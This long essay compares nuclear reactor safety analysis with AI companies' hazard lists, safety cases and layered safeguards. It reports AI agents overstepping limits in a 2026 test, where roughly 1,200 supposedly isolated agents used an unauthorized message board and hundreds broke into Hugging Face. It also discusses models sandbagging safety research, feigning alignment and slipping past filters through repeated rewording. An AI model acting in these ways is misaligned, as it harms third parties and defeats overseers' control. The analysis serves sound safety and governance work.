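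On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a coming model called Astra. In the meantime, it held back some large training runs until it had met new security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI had also learned that one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. No revised version seems to have appeared by the start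 of December.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds. Its first policy tied each capability level to required safeguards. The current one, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals and on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. According to an unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the threats it assesses include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) and AI that compresses two years of AI research into one year.

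The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and says adopting it broke promises people had relied on. GovAI thought that, on balance, Anthropic was better off being honest about its constraints than retaining commitments it would not follow.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still uses capability levels. The company added harmful manipulation and resistance to shutdown to the framework in September 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework*, 2025). The April 2026 version added a set of "tracked" levels in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged this version an improvement overall but found that it still relied on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

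OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of hazards in 2025, saying that such risks did not fit its criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. OpenAI could make this change on its own, whereas a reactor applicant cannot drop an accident that is named in the regulations.

### Harms named in state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

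- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers similar harms. The legislature originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, then amended the law to follow California's more closely.

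The numbers in these definitions describe how severe an incident must be to qualify, but neither state specifies how unlikely a developer must make one. SB 53 leaves that to the developer's own framework. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for both state laws and the European Union's AI Act, so legislators have to some extent adopted the companies' lists.

### Four named risks and a duty to look for more

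The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that gives developers one way to show they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

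The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.** A model might make such weapons easier to obtain or more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People might no longer be able to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- **Cyber offence.** A model might enable large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
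- **Harmful manipulation.** A model might help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A signatory must also search for other systemic risks, starting by compiling possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power. The signatory must draw on what it knows about similar models, on serious incidents and near misses, and on information from the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for overseeing such models. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

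European nuclear regulators require a similar search for accidents beyond the design basis. That requirement does not show whether any such search could be complete for general-purpose AI.

The next step comes closest to reactor practice. For each risk, the signatory must write scenarios of how the harm could occur. It then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance. For the four named risks, these tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and at least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

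The comparison must include a safety margin that allows for improvements after testing, for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for people getting around the safeguards. This is the same idea as the pessimism in Appendix K, but the Code has no equivalent of the rule that adds 20% to decay heat. Each signatory also chooses its own scenarios and how detailed to make them. Two developers may therefore analyze quite different biological attacks, whereas all applicants for water-cooled reactors analyze the break of their largest coolant pipe.

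A signatory may continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It normally has to involve independent evaluators and must send the AI Office a report on the model, but it does not need the office's approval before release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code has already affected OpenAI's list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Code and SB 53, has risk tiers for all four risks the Code names, including harmful manipulation. The Preparedness Framework still leaves out persuasion, so OpenAI now works from two lists.

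| Hazard | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the model acts without meaningful oversight |
| Faster AI research | Yes | Yes | As a cause of lost control | No |
| Escape from human control | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
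| Manipulation | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### A broken pipe and a biological weapon

Every list includes help with biological weapons, which developers have studied for years. The table below compares OpenAI's High threshold for this hazard with the large-break loss-of-coolant accident.

| Item | Large pipe break | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | A main coolant pipe breaks at a stated place | None stated |
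| Method of analysis | Computer simulation of the plant's response | Automated tests, expert attempts to obtain dangerous help, and judgment |
| Limit | 2,200°F for the cladding, plus four other criteria | "Meaningful" help for a novice, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Conservative assumptions | Loss of the grid and one further failure, with other margins set by rule | Tests of versions trained not to refuse, and a higher rating when OpenAI cannot rule it out |
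| Reviewer | NRC staff, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and the Commission | An internal advisory group, company leaders and a board committee |
| Result of failure | No license until the applicant fixes the problem | Stronger safeguards or a delayed release |

A plant that exceeds the 2,200°F limit fails, but OpenAI may release a model that reaches High once the safeguards are adequate. The High threshold therefore works more like the NRC's frequency classes, which determine how strictly an applicant must analyze an event. The equivalent of the 2,200°F limit would be a limit on how much dangerous help may get past the safeguards, and OpenAI has not set one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the framework, criticizes the sections on safeguards because they "generally don’t say anything about level of assurance".

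A capability threshold also leaves out the people who would misuse the model. Suppose that 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. One would succeed about every 100 years. If a model raised each group's chance to one in 1,000, one would succeed every ten years. Now suppose that safeguards block the model's help in 90 of the 100 attempts. The expected number of successes per year is then

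90 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.019,

or about one every 53 years, which is still almost twice the original risk. All these figures are invented. A developer can test how much a model helps and how often the safeguards hold, but it has little way of knowing how many groups are trying. That number plays the same part as the frequency of an initiating event, and reactor engineers can at least count lost grid connections.

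Competition can also affect the requirements. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, and Anthropic's policy has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". In reactor licensing, a less safe reactor at another company doesn't entitle an NRC applicant to a higher temperature limit.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to AI developers, since reactor regulators in the 1960s also had to rely largely on judgment. OpenAI followed the same principle as assuming that a pump fails when it treated Astra as possibly Critical before it was sure, even though this slowed work on the model.

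### What a safety case asks for

After using a list of hazards to decide what to examine, a developer can write a safety case to try to show that the results are good enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The main parts of a safety case are the scope (which system, used where), the safety objectives, the arguments and the evidence.

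Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how to build one. The developer defines the AI system and its setting, names the outcomes it must prevent, and breaks the system into parts. It then assesses how each part could contribute to those outcomes, and finally how the parts could do so together. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument:

1. The model is unable to cause the harm, even without safeguards.
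2. The model might be able to, but the safeguards would stop it.
3. The model could cause the harm despite the safeguards, but it reliably behaves as intended.
4. AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

The first argument, that a model is unable to cause the harm, is the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models become more capable. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, it could no longer make this argument and had to show that its safeguards worked or that the model behaved well.

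*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator set limits on risk and that a developer show a high-risk model's risk is below them before developing or deploying it. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and the developer's security, safety culture and emergency plans. This is closer to reactor licensing than any framework now in force, because the developer would not choose its own limits and weak evidence would count against the developer.

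Neither proposal includes a list of accidents. Whoever writes a safety case normally has to identify the hazards as well as address them, much as an applicant under Part 53 starts without a list.

### A published example

Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025 is an example of such an argument. It concerned the risk that a model already in use, mainly Claude Opus 4, would act against its developers' intentions and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

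Anthropic's argument had two general premises, that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. The company was moderately confident in each but did not consider them sufficient by themselves, so it also examined specific routes to harm, such as a model secretly doing poor work on safety research. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall rating but disagreed with parts of the argument.

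The report went further than a capability threshold because it traced specific ways harm could happen, so outsiders could dispute individual steps. But it stated no numerical limit to compare "very low" with, and the second premise becomes weaker with each more capable model. Anthropic has since made Risk Reports a central part of its policy. In April 2026 it authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to act as a check on the company, to request external reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

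### Safety cases before training

OpenAI now wants safety cases before it continues a training run as well as before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, covers reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

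Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, a safety case must cover training the model to behave as intended, keeping it in an isolated computing environment, and monitoring what it does. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, describes how the review would work. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

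The dissent report is a useful addition because people who want a training run to go ahead may not look hard for reasons to stop it. But its author and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, whereas the NRC does not employ the people whose reactors it reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. Google DeepMind also requires an internal body to approve a safety case before a model is deployed broadly, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

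OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a version for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each set capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce it.

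OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N].

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Perplexity would give regulators an exact number, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their results and that the measure doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

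A perplexity figure would also be less informative than a cladding temperature, because engineers had measured how heat damages cladding, but nobody has established how a model's perplexity relates to the harm it could do.

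## Can the hazards of general-purpose AI be bounded?

The current lists are short, but the critics' objection applies to longer ones too. For a reactor, a few analyzed design-basis accidents represent all the others. The critics argue that no list of cases could do this for general-purpose AI.

### What a reactor analyst can take for granted

A power reactor has one purpose, to make heat for a turbine, so engineers know what normal operation looks like and can treat any departure from it as a disturbance. Users decide what a general-purpose model is for, often long after its release. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that such models lack an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly, such as highways in clear weather. A car that is safe in those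 conditions may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Without a stated domain, Khlaaf argues, the number of possible uses makes a model's risk "intractable" to evaluate.

Before a reactor is built, engineers can also calculate how much dangerous material, such as radioactive iodine, its core will hold. AI developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training because, as Khlaaf explains, the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that failing to bring out an ability in testing does not prove that the model lacks it. Users can also extend a model's abilities by connecting it to new tools.

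Engineers have tested the physics of a reactor, from how hot cladding behaves to what happens when a pipe is severed, but nobody has a validated theory of when an AI model will do something harmful. Analysts cannot build such a theory from the failure rates of parts, as they can for a power grid, because neural networks do not divide neatly into parts with separate functions.

Finally, people who want to misuse a model search for the most damaging way to do it and can share what they find, whereas no one chooses the size of an accidental pipe break. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a capable model may discover ways to fail that its designers never considered. They compare the analyst's task to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

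Active opponents also weaken the usual statistical argument. Suppose a developer sends a model a million typical requests and gets no dangerous answer. The developer can then be 95% confident that the failure rate on such requests is below about three in a million. If users send 100 million such requests a day, up to about 300 could still get dangerous answers. The estimate does not apply to someone who keeps rewording a request until one version works, because those requests are not typical.

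*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explains that AI risk modelers have to pick a few scenarios from a vast number, so the total risk they estimate may well be only a lower bound. A lower bound can help a developer choose between two safeguards, but it cannot show that a model is safe. Reactor analysts also pick a few cases, but they look for bounding ones, which give them an upper bound. Applying the reactor method to AI requires finding an upper bound too, or a way to do without one.

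### Is the comparison with nuclear technology misleading?

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the common objections. The objections are that software is intangible and hard to inspect, that AI develops faster than nuclear technology did, that private companies lead the work, and that people disagree about the risks.

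Many of these objections concern weapons, treaties and international inspectors. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, try to avoid those objections by comparing AI with civil nuclear power, where the danger is an accident too large for any company to pay for. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject comparisons with the nuclear arms race but want AI in defense and critical infrastructure to meet standards derived from nuclear risk analysis.

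Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even if the two are not very alike. The comparison gives researchers concepts and warnings, and they learn something even when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good defense of the research, but it helps regulators less. They need rules that work, and whether a rule works depends more on particular features of AI than on its overall resemblance to nuclear technology.

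### A list can bound without being complete

Nobody claimed that the list of reactor accidents was complete, so it is unfair to demand a complete list of hazards for AI. The reactor list is useful despite its gaps because an accident that threatens the fuel has to upset the balance between the heat the core makes and the heat the coolant removes. An overlooked cause will therefore often have an effect that engineers have already analyzed.

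AI developers have at least one bounding case of this kind. Users keep finding new ways to get around models' refusals of dangerous requests. A developer can test a version of the model trained not to refuse, rather than testing every workaround. In principle, no workaround should get more help from the original model than that version provides.

A developer can also add a margin for later improvements. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case allows for a year of improvements to prompts and supporting software, and for further training with more than 10% of the original training's computing power. Once a model's abilities grow beyond this margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. Nobody has measurements to show how large the margin should be.

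However, tests of the version that never refuses cover only the abilities that someone thought to check. A model that gives no useful help with a virus may still be good at manipulating voters, and there is no common scale for deciding which is the worse case. Engineers at least know that closing a valve faster can produce a higher pressure.

A numerical limit does not remove this problem. The safety objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is to keep the chance of a model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in 10 million per year. Tests of a model's abilities do not produce a frequency, so experts must use judgment to estimate one from the results. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable" and recommend using them mainly to help set capability thresholds. They also point out that someone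 must decide which scenarios a risk limit covers before choosing the limit, which produces another list.

### Protecting functions instead of predicting events

After Fukushima, US plants bought portable pumps and generators that are useful whatever caused the loss of power. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) catalogs strategies for systems built on language models, including some that also don't require anyone to predict the event, such as several layers of defense and designs that can absorb a disaster and recover from it.

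For AI, the functions to protect might be the ability to stop a model, confine it, see what it is doing, and prevent theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces). A working stop switch is useful whether an agent went wrong because of a careless instruction, a flaw in its training or a malicious user. This approach suits AI agents that run on the developer's own computers, where the developer can interrupt them.

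The method is less suited to harm from information. If a reactor performs its three safety functions, the public is safe regardless of what happened earlier. Nobody has shown that any set of functions is sufficient in this way for AI. A developer can switch off a model that has just explained how to make a weapon, but the user still has the explanation.

Publishing a model's weights also removes most of these functions, because anyone can then run a copy that the developer can neither stop nor watch. Even when a model runs only on the developer's own computers, somebody has to notice a problem in time. Reactor operators usually have minutes or hours to restore cooling before decay heat does damage, but an AI agent can send out a stolen file in seconds.

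### Capping the harm

Limiting the fuel in a reactor caps the radioactive material that any accident can release, including an accident nobody foresaw. A research reactor's maximum hypothetical accident relies on the same idea. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* lists this strategy as "regulate by limiting". A developer can limit who may use a model, what it may access and how many copies may run.

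This can produce a real upper bound. If 1,000 agents can each spend at most $100 a day, together they cannot spend more than $100,000 a day, however badly they reason. An agent that can read a database but has no means of changing it cannot delete the records, so the analyst does not need to know why it might try.

The limits on an agent are usually software, though, and software can fail. An agent without permission to use the internet may still find a way to reach it, whereas a small reactor core cannot release more iodine than it contains. A permission is more like a containment building than a fuel limit, because it bounds the hazard only while the barrier holds. Regulators faced the same problem with containments in the 1960s.

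A cap also has to limit the right quantity. A spending limit does not stop an agent from publishing medical records. Dangerous knowledge offers no obvious quantity to cap, because one correct answer may be enough and people can copy it. Tighter limits also make a general-purpose model less general. A company that sells access to millions of people has a strong commercial reason to loosen those limits, whereas a reactor owner has no similar reason to put extra fuel in a small core.

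### Licensing a stated use

Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain for AI systems, which currently lack one. The assessor would describe the application, the people involved, how the system interacts with its surroundings, and the groups it might harm. A model intended for many fields would need a separate assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle.

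Restricting a model to one application makes the problem much smaller. A model that summarizes a radiologist's notes can leave out a tumor or attribute a finding to the wrong patient, and a hospital can list such failures, test for them and set a limit on them. The hospital need not ask whether the same model could help plan a cyberattack if its version accepts only notes and returns only summaries. The EU's AI Act already treats some applications this way. Kierans and colleagues explain that it defines high-risk systems mainly by intended use and predictable misuse in areas such as education, employment and policing.

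The number of assessments could still be large. Khlaaf's illustrative categories include 17 fields of application and eight kinds of people involved, such as end users and data owners, and these alone make 136 combinations. Many will be irrelevant to a given product, but somebody has to decide which.

A more serious difficulty is that an attacker will not apply for a license. Licensing particular uses can prevent accidents in hospitals and banks, but anyone with direct access to the underlying model can still misuse it. Buhl and colleagues accept this and expect that safety cases for frontier models will often cover settings where many users can do more or less what they like. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a safety case traditionally concerns a specific application in a defined environment, and that there is no standard method for assessing "general" safety.

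The two sides are partly answering different questions. A hospital needs to know whether a product is safe for its patients, and Khlaaf's approach can establish that. The developer needs to know whether releasing the model is safe for everyone else. A developer that defines the setting narrowly may make its argument more convincing by leaving out the main danger, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that people who write safety cases have an incentive to do this. A license for particular uses would solve both problems only if the developer also blocked all other uses, which again means relying on a barrier.

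### Choosing an adversary

Nuclear regulators have had to plan for intelligent opponents too. No plant could withstand every possible attack, so the NRC defines a "design-basis threat", which specifies the attackers a plant must withstand. Section 73.1 of the agency's regulations describes well-trained, armed attackers who are willing to die and may have inside help, a vehicle bomb and the ability to mount a cyberattack. The NRC keeps some details secret, such as the number of attackers.

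The NRC limits which attackers a plant's owner must defend against. Under section 50.13, an applicant does not have to design its plant to resist an attack by an enemy of the United States, since defending the country is the government's job. In 2007 the NRC also left the deliberate crash of an airliner out of the design-basis threat. Two years later it required designers of new reactors to assess such a crash as an event beyond the design basis.

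*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, does something similar for the theft of model weights. It defines five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop, from amateurs at the lowest level to top-priority operations by the most capable states at the highest. A developer that claims the third level, for example, has to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Testers can imitate such attackers and see whether the defenses hold, but they would have nothing definite to test if the developer claimed only that its model was "secure".

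The approach depends on assuming a strong enough attacker, much as Fukushima's defenses depended on the assumed height of the tsunami. AI also makes that assumption go out of date, because a capable model can help an amateur do what used to take a professional. Jackson and colleagues note that most AI risk models are static, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Designers can consult MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of cyberattack techniques, but there is no equivalent for biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

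RAND's levels also do not cover people who misuse a model through an ordinary account, and these people can try again after each failure. Engineers often rate a safety function by how seldom it fails when needed. In a table of such ratings, Khlaaf and Myers West give the second of four levels as a failure on between 0.1% and 1% of demands. A filter that fails on one request in 500 would meet that standard. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 1,500 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, because

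1 − (1 − 0.002)^1,500 ≈ 0.95.

A filter with this failure rate is therefore inadequate against a persistent attacker unless the developer also notices and blocks repeated attempts. Reactors differ in this respect, because a force that attacks one is unlikely to be able to try again.

### Looking for hazards nobody has listed

All of these approaches are more reliable if analysts first search thoroughly for hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for this purpose. They think it is impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, so they sample the possibilities systematically.

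An assessor examines the AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor takes one item at a time, imagines it at the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and asks what harm becomes possible, whether from mistakes or from doing something too well. The assessor then traces the steps from that item to the harm. For example, careless programmers might use flawed code written by a model, which could lead to failures across many companies at once.

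The assessor gives each scenario a severity from one to six and a broad band of likelihood instead of an exact probability, and records the evidence and assumptions. When assessors disagree widely, they examine each other's reasoning. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to a precise answer to the wrong one, so they deliberately give up detail for breadth.

The method's questions are useful, but its four aspects do not follow from a physical law as a reactor's heat balance does, so an assessor has no similar reason to think they cover every hazard. There is also little evidence yet of how well the method works. In 2025 the tool was an early test version of a spreadsheet, which its first users were still trying out. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible" in their workshop paper, but Wisakanto is a co-author.

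Combining the estimates is difficult too. Suppose an attack has five steps and someone using an AI model has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is one in 100,000 if the steps are independent, but one in ten if a single underlying ability decides all of them. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at the others. This is the same error as multiplying the failure rates of two pumps that share a cause of failure.

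System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from how a system is controlled rather than from broken parts. The analyst names the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls the system, the commands they can give and the information they get back. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe and looks for possible causes. The AI examples in this table are invented.

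| How a control action can be unsafe | Reactor example | Possible example with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | At Three Mile Island, operators left a backup valve open for more than two hours | Nobody pauses agents that have left their test environment |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | The same operators cut back the emergency cooling | A filter stops a hospital from repairing a security flaw |
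| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Operators at Salem shut the reactor down after 25 seconds | An alert arrives after the agents have sent data out |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A diesel generator at Vogtle kept shutting itself down | Monitoring stops overnight while the agents keep working |

STPA can find accidents in which every component works, as the emergency pumps did at Three Mile Island. Khlaaf considers it necessary for analyzing behavior that emerges from interactions between a system's parts. She is more critical of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which an engineer asks how each part could fail. She argues that FMEA suits hardware that fails at random, whereas software fails because of its design.

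The available trial results are somewhat more favorable to FMEA. According to Kierans and colleagues, Rismani and colleagues found in 2023 that both STPA and FMEA uncover social and technical hazards in the development of machine-learning systems, but that developers also have to keep monitoring the systems after release. This is compatible with Khlaaf's criticism, since FMEA may help people notice a hazard without giving a meaningful failure rate. These results don't show what share of the hazards either method finds, which an upper bound would require.

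### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 is a useful test of these ideas. Its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In METR's view, they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test would score them.

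The hazard was already on the published lists.

| List | Relevant category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Cybersecurity | It names the ability, but requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Cyber offence and loss of control | Both describe the kind of harm that a larger incident could cause |
| California's SB 53 | Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | It applies only to catastrophic risk |

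The assumptions about the test were wrong. OpenAI underestimated the model, left it unmonitored, and relied on an isolated environment whose isolation failed. The framework focused on what might happen after release, but the evaluation itself started the accident. Analysts made a similar mistake before Three Mile Island when they left the operators out of their analyses.

Most of the approaches to bounding AI hazards would have had difficulty with the attack of July 11–13. The isolated environment was meant to limit the harm, and it failed. OpenAI could stop the agents, but according to its August report, it did not trace the attack to them until July 20. A license for the stated use would have covered a supervised cyber evaluation, but the agents did their damage by leaving that setting. RAND's security levels concern protecting a model from people who try to steal it, whereas in this case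 the model carried out the attack.

A deliberately pessimistic case might have done better. OpenAI could have assumed that the agents were more capable than its tests had shown and that the isolation would fail, then asked what the agents could reach and who would notice. An STPA analyst would have asked much the same about the command to pause the agents. Neither approach would necessarily have predicted the message board, because an analyst can examine only the connections in the diagram. But OpenAI could have seen that nobody was watching the agents without predicting the message board.

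## Could AI safeguards be required to survive any single failure?

When the isolation around OpenAI's test agents failed in July 2026, no other safeguard stopped them from attacking Hugging Face. A single-failure rule for AI would forbid such an arrangement. For each listed hazard, the developer would have to show that if any one safeguard failed, along with everything that depends on it, the remaining safeguards would keep the harm within a stated limit.

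The EU's AI Act does not require AI safeguards to survive any single failure. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that under the Act, developers "may" use redundancy to make a system robust, so backups are optional.

### A failure analysis for a chatbot

Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot that knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. It has four safeguards:

- **Refusal training** makes the model turn down dangerous requests, but it still answers 8% of them.
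- **A classifier**, which is a separate model, reads each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. It misses 5%.
- **Account checks** limit each person to one account. They also let approved scientists use the model without the classifier.
- **Monitoring** leads to a ban once an account has sent 100 dangerous requests.

The company also needs a limit, here ten useful answers per person. A limit above zero is defensible. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it worries less about a single answer slipping through because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over several steps. Anthropic likewise does not design its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

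All the numbers in this example are invented. Where two filters remain, the table multiplies their miss rates.

| Safeguard that fails | What fails with it | Useful answers for one attacker | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4 | Yes |
| Refusal training | Nothing | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | Yes |
| Classifier | Nothing | 100 × 0.08 = 8 | Yes |
| Account checks | The classifier, if the attacker poses as an approved scientist, and the bans, if the attacker keeps opening new accounts | 80 from ten accounts | No |
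| Monitoring | The bans | Ten after 2,500 requests, and more after that | No |

The deployment fails the test in two places, the account checks and the monitoring. Beating the account checks also switches off the classifier, like a diesel generator whose failure also stops a pump. Anthropic does let some users reach models whose output its classifiers do not restrict. If the classifier stayed on for everyone, an attacker with ten accounts would get only four useful answers. A cap of 2,000 biology questions per account would fix the monitoring problem by limiting the attacker to eight useful answers.

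The analysis revealed both weaknesses without an estimate of how likely any safeguard is to fail, but it required information about how well each safeguard performs when it is working. Unlike a working pump, which delivers its full flow, a working classifier still misses some requests.

### What the table takes for granted

The table treats the safeguards as separate components. If the monitoring relied on alerts from the classifier, a classifier failure would also stop the bans, and the company would fail that test too. Refusal training is especially hard to separate, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of biology. To simulate its failure, a developer needs a version of the model that does not refuse, such as the "helpful-only" versions that OpenAI tests.

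The table also assumes that the filters miss different requests. In the worst case, the model answers every request that the classifier misses. The two filters together would then miss 5% of requests instead of 0.4%, and without monitoring an attacker would have ten useful answers after 200 requests instead of 2,500. The problem also affects the rows with one filter left, because the classifier may handle wording that gets past the refusal training badly too.

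Finally, the developer must be able to test each safeguard with the others removed. Otherwise it cannot tell whether that safeguard or another one blocked an attack.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI models safe with seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Three of the techniques take few resources to use with current models. They train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another model's ratings, or on a weaker model's supervision. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. Six of the seven techniques could also fail if a model applied its safety training to new situations in a dangerous way.

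Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than measurement. It covers techniques for building a model, not the layers around a finished one. In the chatbot example, a company that used all three cheap techniques would arguably still have only one safeguard, its refusal training.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. In both sets, models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar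 mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

These results are suggestive, but they come from general-knowledge questions, not attacks on a safeguard. Even two models with nothing in common could choose the same wrong answer if it were plausible enough. The 60% figure also covers only cases where both models are wrong, and doesn't measure how often that happens.

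Overlapping errors limit what a developer can gain by having several models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

### Do safeguards miss the same things?

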